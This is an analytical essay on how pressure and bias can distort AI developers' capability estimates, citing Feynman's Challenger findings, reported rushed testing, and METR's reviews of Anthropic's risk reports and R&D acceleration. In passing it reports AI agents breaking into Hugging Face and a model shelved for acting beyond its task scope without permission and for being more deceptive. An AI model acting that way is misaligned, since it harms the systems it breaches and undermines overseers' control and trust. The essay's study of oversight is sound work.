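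The Space Shuttle provides a clearer case. After the shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report. In it he described how NASA certified the turbine blades in one of the main engines' fuel pumps. NASA seems to have started from the US aviation regulator's practice. Two sample engines had to run without failure for twice the certified time, and a cracked blade counted as a failure. Then some blades cracked in tests after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. NASA made 1,375 seconds the new limit, which removed the safety factor of two. Defenders of the limit also argued that only a completely broken blade should count as a failure, a definition under which no engine had ever failed.

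Each step had an argument behind it, and Feynman accepted that the last one might be correct, because three engines had run for a long time with cracked blades and none had broken. He blamed the launch schedule, saying that engineers could not meet the original criteria in time, so people altered them "subtly, and often with apparently logical arguments".

AI developers also rewrite their criteria while working to a release schedule, so their criteria could drift in the same way. But NASA gave up an established safety margin, whereas AI thresholds are a few years old at most and nobody knows yet where they should be set. A revised AI threshold is therefore weaker evidence of pressure than NASA's revised limit.

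### Cutting test time and effort

Ending a test early lowers the estimate if testers would have found more with more time. In the UK AI Security Institute's cyberattack simulation, performance was still rising at the largest token budget, which suggests that this effect can be large.

In July 2024 the Washington Post, citing three unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressure to rush their tests of GPT-4o to meet a launch date set by leaders. The tests took one week. An unnamed representative of the testing team told the paper that this was enough but that the timing had been tight. OpenAI denied cutting corners, though it acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff.

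In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight unnamed people, reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models. Testers of GPT-4 had six months, and one said some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation.

Both accounts rest on anonymous sources, but there were several, and OpenAI's response to the first report partly supports it. The accounts are good evidence that some staff felt rushed, but they don't show that OpenAI made a wrong determination. To show that, somebody would have to test the same model for longer and find a capability that the original testers missed.

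Later figures show that outside testers still had little time with new models. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy organisation that grades AI companies on safety, recorded that no outside tester had more than three weeks of continuous access to GPT-5 before its release in 2025. OpenAI was already using the model widely inside the company when those tests finished. Google DeepMind allowed up to five weeks for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and xAI said it allowed more than five for Grok 4. The number of weeks is only a rough guide to how much testing was possible, since a tester with good tools and help from the developer can do more in two weeks than another can in five. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers usually set such terms in private contracts and can strongly influence the timing and scope of an assessment.

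Public evidence from 2026 shows OpenAI's leaders accepting delays. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that when the company could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capabilities, it expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. More than three weeks passed before it announced its determination. OpenAI also wrote that it had paused certain frontier training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. It held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted one of them on 28 August.

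These statements are on the record and describe costly decisions. But a pause in training doesn't necessarily give testers more time with a finished model, so the statements don't establish whether the short deadlines of 2025 have ended.

### Wording and follow-up questions

Technical workers in METR's 2026 survey reported much larger gains in speed than in value. A company could therefore report its staff's answers accurately and still influence the estimate, by asking only about value if it wanted to stay below an acceleration threshold, or only about speed if it wanted to impress customers.

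Asking whether a model could fully replace a researcher is likely to give an even lower estimate, because staff can truthfully say no while the model does half their work. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) similarly objected that the argument in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report missed the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it.

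Follow-up questions can also bias a survey, even if each one is reasonable. Suppose a company asks 20 employees whether a model can do a certain job. Ten believe it can and ten believe it can't, but one in five in each group misreads the question and gives the opposite answer. On average, 8 of the believers say yes, and so do 2 of the others. The errors cancel, so the total of 10 yes answers is correct.

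Now the company goes back to everyone who said yes and asks them to check their answer. The 2 who misread the question correct themselves, and the total falls to 8. If the company had gone back only to those who said no, the total would have risen to 12. Every correction is genuine, but the result is wrong because the company checked only one group's answers. The bias would be larger if employees took a follow-up question as a hint about which answer their managers wanted. Anthropic made this kind of mistake when it followed up selectively in a staff survey for its February 2026 risk report.

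### Choosing among several estimates

Suppose three teams estimate the same capability. Their estimates are independent and unbiased, and each team's errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation s. Leadership sees all three estimates and reports the lowest.

For any three numbers, the distance from the lowest to the highest is half the sum of the three distances between pairs. Two of these estimates differ by 2s/√π on average, or about 1.13s. The average distance from the lowest to the highest is therefore

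½ × 3 × 2s/√π = 3s/√π ≈ 1.69s.

Because the bell curve is symmetric, the lowest estimate is on average half this distance below the true value:

3s/(2√π) ≈ 0.85s.

The reported estimate is about 0.85 standard deviations too low on average, even though no team was biased. The error grows to about 1.16 standard deviations with five teams to choose from and 1.54 with ten.

This can easily change a determination. Suppose the true acceleration is 2.1, the threshold is 2, and s is 0.3. A single estimate falls below the threshold 37% of the time, the average of three estimates 28% of the time, and the lowest of the three 75% of the time. Likewise, if the true acceleration were 1.9 and a company that preferred a high number reported the highest of three estimates, that number would exceed the threshold 75% of the time.

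Leadership can get the same effect with only one team by sending back any estimate above the threshold and accepting the first one that falls below it. With up to three tries and independent errors, the chance of ending up below the threshold is again 75%. This pressure is hard to recognise because asking for a second look at a surprising result is normal scientific practice. The practice is a problem only if leadership never sends back the results it likes.

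If the errors have correlation r, the average shortfall becomes 0.85s × √(1 − r). That is about 0.38s when r = 0.8 and 0.76s when r = 0.2. Differences between rival methods' errors improve the average, but they also give leadership a wider range of estimates to choose from. A company that collects rival estimates gets the benefit only if it publishes them all or decides how to combine them before it sees them.

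Rival estimates rarely measure exactly the same thing, which makes it easier to justify picking one. When METR investigated Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, it found that benchmark scores had been growing at about 1.9 times their earlier rate. Staff who used the company's most capable internal model said it made them around 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic could quote either number accurately, but the two would give readers very different ideas of how fast its research was moving.

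NASA had a much wider range of estimates. Working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, and management put it at 1 in 100,000. If management had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. Feynman also collected estimates of the chance that the main engines would cause a mission to fail:

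| Source of the estimate | Chance of failure per flight |
|---|---|
| Independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| NASA engineers at the Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

He made his own estimate from the test record. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, but only three times in the second half. He thought it reasonable to expect at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. At about 500 seconds per flight, that is a chance of 1 in 500 per engine per flight, before counting the known but unfixed problems.

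Management's figure was ten times lower than even the manufacturer's, so management had not simply picked the lowest of its engineers' estimates. Its estimate for the whole shuttle, 1 in 100,000, also turned out to be far too low. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. If management's estimate had been right, the chance of losing two or more would have been less than one in a million.

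Feynman could not say for certain why management's figure was so low. He thought NASA might have wanted to assure the government of its success to protect its funding, or managers might have sincerely believed the figure, which would mean they had almost no idea what their own engineers thought. The case therefore shows how much leadership's estimate can differ from that of the people doing the work, but not how much of the difference came from pressure.

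Technical staff can also be wrong. Rocketdyne's engineers built the Shuttle's engine, yet they were far more optimistic than the NASA engineers at Marshall. NASA's range safety officer could look back at nearly 2,900 rocket flights, of which 121 had failed. Nobody has a comparable record of AI models that crossed a threshold, so a disagreement between managers and researchers at an AI company could last much longer before events settled it.

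The shuttle programme's checks on its flight software avoided these problems. A separate group treated the programmers as adversaries and tested each program as a customer would. It found errors only about six times, and each was taken very seriously. Feynman thought this work was of the highest quality, although managers had already suggested reducing the tests to save money. The checkers worked within the same programme as the engine staff, so a check can be effective without coming from outside.

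### Deciding what the public reads

A company can also publish an incomplete version of a sound estimate. METR read the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, along with other internal data. It concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic's redactions limited how much detail METR could give about its own estimates.

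Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In the reply quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing exactly what drove the speedup would reveal commercially sensitive information and help other companies go faster. He also wrote that METR had complete independence and that many of its conclusions matched his own.

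This is stronger evidence than the reports of shortened testing, because a named organisation had seen both versions and a named executive replied. It shows that the omissions led readers of the public report to underestimate the acceleration. It doesn't show that Anthropic's leaders believed the lower figure or wanted others to believe it, and McCandlish's reasons for secrecy are plausible.

OpenAI has similar control over its system cards, the safety documents published with new models. It agrees on excerpts with outside testers but has the final say on what goes in, according to the Future of Life Institute. It lets testers check its summary of their findings for factual errors first, which protects them from misquotation, but an accurate summary can still leave out the most worrying result. Brundage and colleagues note that public information rarely lets outsiders tell whether "negative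 findings were softened or withheld".

### How a role biases honest judgement

Pressure can affect what people sincerely believe, as well as what leaders knowingly choose. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) call this "moral seduction" in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, and argue that professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

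Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested the idea in three experiments. In the first, 139 professional auditors from a large US accounting firm judged five difficult accounting cases with no clear right answer. Half read that the company in question had hired them as its auditor, and half that they worked for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor. When asked for their own view of the correct accounting, those working for the company were also somewhat more favourable to it, but that difference was not statistically significant.

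Some auditors worked out their own answer before they saw the company's, and others did so afterwards. The order made no detectable difference. This is weak evidence that having reviewers form their own view first does not reduce bias, although a study of this size could have missed a modest benefit.

The second experiment tested whether people could put a role aside when they had a reason to. In groups of four, 112 paid volunteers played a buyer, a seller and an agent for each, and negotiated the sale of a company. The agents then gave a valuation that only the experimenter would see. Each agent earned a $3 bonus if it came within $3 million of a panel of professors' valuation, which was $14 million. Although all the agents had read the same information, the sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million.

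The agents knew that their role might have affected them but badly underestimated how much. The buyers' agents thought it had lowered their valuations by about $0.1 million on average, but their valuations were $4.2 million below the experts'. Whether an agent received a fixed fee, a share of the result or a chance of future business made no significant difference to the private valuations. In the third experiment, all agents received a fixed fee, and some spent a few minutes getting to know the person they represented. The gap between the two sides appeared again, and personal contact did not significantly widen it.

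These experiments make it plausible that an AI company's staff could sincerely underestimate a model because they identify with the people who want to release it. They also suggest that a fixed salary or a promise of honesty isn't enough protection. But they don't show how large the effect is at AI developers. The volunteers were mostly young people recruited around two universities, and the stakes were a few dollars. The professional auditors' approval rates differed by only eight percentage points. These auditors may have been unusually careful because they had all recently left Arthur Andersen, which had shut down after a court convicted it of obstructing justice. An AI researcher also has loyalties beyond an employer, such as to a profession or a safety team.

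The buyers' and sellers' agents erred in opposite directions, so predicting which way people will err requires knowing which result their side wants, as well as that they have a conflict of interest. For AI developers, the desired result varies.

### Reasons to prefer a high estimate

A company has reason to prefer a low estimate when crossing a threshold would bring delays, tighter security or outside review. But investors may reward a high estimate, because a company whose AI speeds up its own research can promise them faster growth. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026. High estimates also attract publicity and help policy campaigns. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to slow down, evidence of rapid acceleration strengthened his case.

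Two announcements from that month show the incentive. In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had achieved an "automated research intern". It defined this as a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would each take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads", which rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic disclosed that Claude models did the rating.

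In both cases, the company chose the definition, made the measurement and stood to gain from a high result. That is a good reason to want a rival estimate, but not evidence that either company distorted its figures. Neither company's strictest commitments depend on that measure. A company can therefore advertise how much research its AI does and still determine, without contradicting itself, that it has not crossed its threshold.

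Outside evaluators have incentives too. METR gets far more attention for finding rapid acceleration than for finding no change. But it also needs developers to keep giving it access, which could make it reluctant to embarrass them. Nobody has measured which incentive is stronger. Commercial auditors would have a more direct reason to please the developer, and Brundage and colleagues want standard contracts to stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor.

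Incentives don't determine what a company does. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its model work over safety concerns, days after Anthropic insisted that its own safety measures were good enough for it to continue. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) pointed out that both companies had share offerings ahead.

### A release that OpenAI shelved

The clearest case of a developer acting on unwelcome results came a month later. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 and build it into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. On 28 September, the day before its annual developer conference, news broke that it had shelved the release because of internal tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the scope of its task and telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen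 GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reported that Jain also said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but noted that the original Wall Street Journal report did not identify the evaluations. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* explained that OpenAI had made the model less likely to give up on difficult tasks, which also made it more likely to carry on without permission.

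A named executive confirmed the decision, so it is good evidence that staff at a leading developer can report a bad result and that leadership will sometimes act on it at a real commercial cost. But the timing may have helped, because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer and the company was under close scrutiny. Releasing another model with the same kind of fault would have been unusually risky.

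The tests also measured the model's behavior rather than its capabilities, so no capability estimate was at stake. OpenAI's earlier decision about the original Astra is more relevant because it did involve one. The company adopted the higher estimate, classed the model as Critical, and limited its most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). That decision had drawbacks, but it also showed potential customers that OpenAI had built an exceptionally powerful model. An outsider can't tell from the decision alone how much each consideration mattered.

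## A review of the developer's own evidence: Anthropic's February 2026 report

In the spring of 2026, METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) in which the company argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk through automated research. Outsiders usually see only a developer's decision and the reasons it chooses to publish, but Anthropic also gave METR unpublished material behind the argument, including the questions from an internal staff survey. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it didn't think Anthropic's evidence was enough to show this.

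### Anthropic's case

The argument takes up about four pages. Anthropic is concerned that AI might come to do most of the work of advancing a field such as energy, cyberwarfare or AI itself. Very fast progress could then shift power between countries, or give a model with dangerous goals the technology to pursue them. Anthropic believed that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate such work and was not very close to doing so. It used AI research as an "early proxy" for the other fields because it understands AI research best.

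Most of its tests could no longer support this conclusion. The model scored at or near the maximum on most tasks in one internal machine-learning set. It scored 0.613 on another set, which included scaled-down versions of projects by Anthropic's researchers. The designer of that test had judged that only a score below 0.6 would rule out the model matching an entry-level researcher. The model did less well on the hardest problems in SWE-bench Verified, solving about 21 of 45 on average. Anthropic also tracked how quickly its models were improving and estimated, with low confidence, that progress had been fairly steady for a year.

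That left a survey of 16 technical staff as the main evidence. The key question was whether better tools and scaffolding (the software around a model) were more than 50% likely to make Opus 4.6 a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought so. They said the model couldn't manage a vague, week-long task on its own and lacked the knowledge of the organisation needed to set priorities.

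The same people estimated that the model had raised their productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. The mean was 152%, according to a passage from the model's system card quoted in the newsletter *The Memo* (lifearchitect, 2026). Some very high answers pulled the mean above the median.

Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the 0.6 cutoff and admitting that the model had passed it. But its determination then depended mostly on the opinions of 16 employees.

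### Problems with the survey

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) grades each objection as minor, significant or critical. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's key conclusion. A significant issue creates real uncertainty about a claim without undermining the key conclusion, and a critical issue puts that conclusion in doubt. The original version of the review covers the report as published, and the updated version assumes that Anthropic will make two corrections.

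| METR's objection | Grade |
|---|---|
| The lowest answer on offer was "under 50%" | Significant |
| Staff may misjudge how AI affects their work | Significant |
| Large acceleration is possible without full automation | Significant |
| Anthropic gave no argument for treating AI research as a proxy for other fields | Significant |
| Anthropic counted a missing answer as a no | Significant (original version only) |
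| Anthropic questioned again only people whose answers implied more risk | Minor |
| The title and wording pointed towards ruling the threshold out | Minor |
| Only 16 people took part | Minor |
| Anthropic left out the word "modest" when describing the question | Minor (original version only) |

The answer options were a basic problem because staff who doubted that the model could replace a researcher could choose nothing lower than "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 had privately put the chance at 30%, they would all have chosen this answer, and Anthropic could have accurately reported that nobody believed the model met the threshold. Yet a 30% chance would hardly support a claim of very low risk. METR recommended adding an option such as "under 1%", or letting people enter any percentage.

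More precise answers might still be wrong. METR pointed to its own developer trial, in which programmers believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. That evidence doesn't clearly count against Anthropic's conclusion, because people who overrate AI's help would make the model look more capable than it is. METR was especially sceptical, though, that staff could judge how much more a model they had barely used might do with better tools. They could easily guess too low. Anthropic noted that some staff were describing their use of earlier versions of the model, and METR asked it to state in future surveys what access respondents had and for how long.

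The wording may also have encouraged low answers. Anthropic called the survey "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" and told staff at the start that it was one of the main inputs for ruling ASL-4, the next safety level, in or out. The heading above the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR did not think it inappropriate to tell staff the survey's purpose, but it thought the title and introduction could make them somewhat more likely to give answers that ruled the level out, and that the heading could anchor them to a low view of the model. The experiments by Moore and colleagues on sincere bias suggest that this could happen even if everyone answered honestly.

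Anthropic's report also slightly overstated the result. The survey question was about "modest" improvements to scaffolding, but the report left that word out, so readers could think that staff had also considered larger improvements and still expected the model to fall short.

Sixteen is a small sample. If 17% of all technical staff had thought the model met the threshold, a random sample of 16 would still have included none of them about one time in twenty. But a larger sample would help only to a limited extent, because the answer of one employee who had got the model to do a researcher's job for a month would be better evidence than the answers of 15 who had never tried.

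### The five people Anthropic asked again

Five of the 16 respondents did not choose "unlikely" at first. Anthropic messaged them directly to clarify their answers and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic disclosed this in the system card, but the summary in the risk report does not mention it.

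One of the five did not directly answer the question again. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the answer as a no. METR objected that the accurate result was 15 people who put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one who gave no direct answer.

One-sided follow-up distorts a count that was right to begin with, but it can improve one that was wrong. Suppose a company surveys 100 employees, of whom 20 believe that a model meets a threshold and 80 believe that it doesn't. A tenth of each group misreads the question and gives the opposite answer. Eighteen of the believers then say yes, and so do 8 of the others, which makes 26. If the company now asks some people to check their answers, and everyone who misread the question corrects the mistake, the count depends on whom it asks:

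| People asked again | Final number of yes answers |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 26 |
| Only those who said yes | 18 |
| Only those who said no | 28 |
| Everyone | 20 |

In this example, asking the yes group again brings the count closer to the truth, from 6 too many to 2 too few. The remaining error comes from the 2 believers who said no by mistake and are never asked again. Anthropic therefore had a good reason to check the five answers. It also had a reason to talk to those five people in particular, since they might have seen the model do something their colleagues hadn't.

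This bias disappears if all the mistakes go in one direction. Someone who imagines an easier threshold than the real one may say yes by mistake but won't say no by mistake. If all the misreadings at Anthropic were of this kind, asking only the five again would have been enough. Anthropic could have tested this by also questioning some of the 11 who had said "unlikely". That would also have shown whether reflection made any of them more optimistic about the model, as it had made some of the five more pessimistic.

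METR was concerned that employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. It had no reason to think that the follow-ups had put strong pressure on anyone in this case, but it had seen only Anthropic's summaries of them. The evidence therefore supports criticizing the method, but not accusing managers of talking people out of their views.

### Acceleration without full automation

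Even a perfect survey would have left a gap in Anthropic's argument. METR gave the example of AI systems that do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people still choose the research direction. Such systems would not have fully automated research, but they could make progress far faster and bring the dangers Anthropic had described.

Anthropic's recommendations for the industry, in the same report, describe a capability to "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of large, top-tier research teams. Anthropic concluded that its models did not have this capability, but most of its evidence was about whether the model could match or replace a researcher. The trend in its models' performance was more relevant to acceleration, but Anthropic had little confidence in that trend.

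The median survey respondent also reported a doubling in productivity. By the conversion Kwa used, even a true doubling of researchers' output would speed up overall progress by only about 1.5 times, but that would still be large enough to deserve discussion in a report on the risks of faster research.

METR also wanted an argument for the claim that AI research would give early warning of automation in other fields. It suggested comparing AI with human experts in each field, or running trials to measure how much AI helps them. METR thought the claim was probably right but did not investigate it deeply, partly because it lacked expertise in areas like biological weapons and cybersecurity. Its agreement therefore adds little to Anthropic's judgement.

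Anthropic addressed acceleration more directly in its next risk report, in August. It said AI was making its research significantly faster, but it didn't yet believe the research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). METR's criticism may have contributed to this change, but Anthropic had also revised its threshold in the meantime.

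ETV Bharat reported that by November, METR had found that Anthropic was developing AI around twice as fast as a year earlier, even though AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. This supports METR's point that large acceleration doesn't require full automation, but it doesn't show that Opus 4.6 had already caused such acceleration in February.

### Why METR still agreed

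METR agreed that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research, but it was uncertain whether that was enough to consider the risk low. It still agreed, based on other evidence, that the risk of a catastrophe was very low. METR had measured the model's time horizon and seen early results on MirrorCode, a coding benchmark. People outside Anthropic had also used the model for months without any credible report that it had substantially automated a dangerous field of research.

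METR also drew on unpublished evidence from Anthropic, including benchmark results, an analysis of how staff used the model, and examples of the model's mistakes. METR thought this evidence made the risk look lower, but it still needed outside evidence to conclude that the risk was very low. If it had seen only the evidence in the published report, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion.

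METR called an issue critical only if it cast doubt on Anthropic's conclusion, and METR already had other reasons to accept that conclusion. Anthropic's argument could therefore have had more than moderate weaknesses even though METR found no critical issues. Without those other reasons, METR would probably have asked Anthropic for much more information and called some issues critical if the answers were not good enough.

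Some of this evidence wasn't available to reviewers until after Anthropic had released the model. In March, when METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's separate report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, it also drew some reassurance from weeks of public use without a major incident. That record is less informative about AI companies themselves, because a company that had automated much of its research might not announce it.

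The review began on 6 March 2026, when Anthropic shared its unpublished supplement. METR sent a list of disagreements on 25 March, a draft on 14 April and both final versions on 27 April, and published them on 8 May. Anthropic had a general right to veto publication but did not use it, and it redacted nothing. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the report's argument nor METR's review covered.

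### Which criticisms led to changes

METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report to state that one respondent had never directly answered the key question, and to add the word "modest". In its announcement, METR said the exact wording might differ and promised another review if Anthropic made other changes that affected METR's opinion. These statements don't confirm that Anthropic made the expected changes.

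Both corrections would make the description of the survey more accurate without making the survey better evidence. The updated review still listed four significant issues and three minor ones. Anthropic would have to run a new survey to fix the answer options or the leading heading. METR also suggested tracking measures that might give earlier warning of acceleration, such as spending on research inputs and the efficiency of algorithms over time.

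OpenAI had more opportunity to act on outside criticism of its gpt-oss experiment in 2025, because it consulted reviewers before running the final version. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. OpenAI said it had adopted nine of the 17, while METR counted eight. OpenAI was more willing to improve its planned tests than to add new ones. By METR's count, it adopted five of seven recommendations on elicitation but only two of six on additional evaluations. It had asked for recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, which ruled out larger changes.

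METR judged that OpenAI had implemented five of the six urgent recommendations. The sixth was to publish clear criteria, with reasons, for when a model had reached the High capability level. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biological and chemical risks in advance, but it did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. METR had helped improve the experiment, but outsiders still could not tell what result would have led OpenAI to a different determination.

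### Withheld or misleading evidence

METR found problems in Anthropic's survey that readers of the risk report could not have seen. It found the missing answer, the leading heading and the dropped word by comparing the published result with the original questions and with Anthropic's account of the follow-ups. It also found the gap in the argument about acceleration, though this didn't require private access. A confirmatory review is well suited to finding cases like these, where a developer's records don't support its claims or its conclusion doesn't follow from its evidence.

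But METR learned of the missing answer because Anthropic told it. METR did not read the follow-up messages or assess whether Anthropic was right to leave non-public evidence out of the report. If a developer ran two surveys and showed the reviewer only the more convenient one, or wrote a misleading summary of what its staff had said, the records could still look consistent. Nothing in METR's review suggests that Anthropic did either.

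METR recognised this weakness after an earlier exercise, its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR acknowledged that it had to assume that Anthropic made many of its claims in good faith, and that its own methods would not work if a developer tried to game the review. It expected verification to become more important over time.

Reviewers could detect some deception, such as a false summary, by choosing respondents at random and speaking to them privately. This wouldn't help if the developer's staff had sincerely underestimated the model. Discovering that would require measuring the capability in another way, as METR had done with its time horizons.

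According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, from the newsletter thezvi (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request an outside review for Anthropic's next report, in August.

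## Two estimates of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating

METR's spring review checked whether Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusion about Opus 4.6. In the autumn of 2026, METR also made its own estimate, using data from inside Anthropic. It published two documents on 5 November: a review of the research section in Anthropic's August risk report, and an assessment of how fast Anthropic was improving its models.

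Anthropic and METR asked nearly the same question within three months of each other, so their answers are the closest thing to a direct test of a developer's capability estimate against an outsider's. Comparing them shows where and why the two estimates differed, but not which was more accurate, because nobody knows the true answer.

### The public and private versions of the August report

On 14 August, Anthropic published its report covering February to July 2026, in which it rated the risk from automated research as low. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company was noticeably less confident in this rating than before, and models had saturated its best task-based tests. Benzinga reported that Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged into its production software.

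According to the public wording quoted in Brinsa (2026), *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, AI had sped up Anthropic's research by a significant amount, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The company's "dramatic acceleration" threshold also requires a doubling, so readers could reasonably infer that Anthropic had not crossed it.

METR also read a private version. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and that the company thought this more likely too high than too low. Anthropic then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration factor of 1.97, according to both Brinsa and Rodriguez (in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*). RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better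 ones, which then help even more.

Since 1.97 is less than 2, the public statement matched Anthropic's best guess. But nobody can measure research acceleration to within two per cent. Suppose that the errors in this figure follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2, which would be very precise for this kind of estimate. The chance that the true value is above 2 is then

P(Z > (2 − 1.97)/0.2) = P(Z > 0.15) ≈ 44%,

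where Z is a standard normal variable. Anthropic's belief that its estimate probably erred on the high side would reduce this chance somewhat. It would still be substantial, and the public wording gave no hint of it. METR suggested, in Brinsa's account, that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". That seems right. Someone who read the public report would have concluded that Anthropic was below its threshold, while someone who read the private one would have concluded that it might already be above it.

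METR could find this difference by reading both versions, without a rival method. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". These views are compatible because the threshold is supposed to give warning before the danger becomes severe.

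### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

METR worked on its own assessment from 12 August to 29 October. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's summary of what it could see. Anthropic provided benchmark scores for unreleased models, along with sample tasks from the tests. It also shared its records of algorithmic efficiency, training compute, staff numbers, code output and spending on AI agents, as well as internal surveys and documents about research that models had done on their own. METR interviewed about 15 key staff on an agreed range of topics that left out particularly sensitive ones. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information because it considered it too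 sensitive.

Much of this data can help rule out other explanations. An outsider who sees only that models are improving faster can't tell whether the cause is AI, more computing power or more researchers. With records of all three, METR could at least compare them.

METR also had help from two Anthropic researchers, whom it believed to be the company's leading experts on measuring this kind of acceleration. They met with METR's staff frequently, collected data for them, ran analyses and commented on the work. Their help probably prevented misunderstandings, but it meant that Anthropic's own specialists helped METR interpret the evidence.

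METR's full report was about 100 pages long. The public version, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), begins by disclosing that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

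METR concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. In a passage that thezvi quotes, METR added that it would not be surprised if the true acceleration was closer to a factor of 1.3 or 3. Those two figures are METR's judgement based on all the evidence, including non-public evidence, and not a calculated confidence interval. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions some disagreement within METR, and Brinsa attributes the conclusion to most of the staff who worked on the assessment.

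### Two years of benchmark progress in one

The main public evidence is the trend in the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In the summary that thezvi quotes, METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8).

Unreleased models strongly influence this result. The Indian Express lists three of them under the codenames METR received: Model 2, which finished training in July, Model 3, in August or September, and Model 4, in September or October. As thezvi points out, one could argue from the public models alone that there was a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. That argument is much harder to make once the internal models are included. An outsider using METR's exact method without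 access to these models could therefore have reached a different conclusion.

METR also repeated the calculation with different statistical methods and benchmarks, and without certain models. The results ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny, though Rodriguez reports that almost all were around two.

The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, in which case some of the recent rise is only catching up. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the comparison misleading. Only the first explanation would mean that 1.9 is too high.

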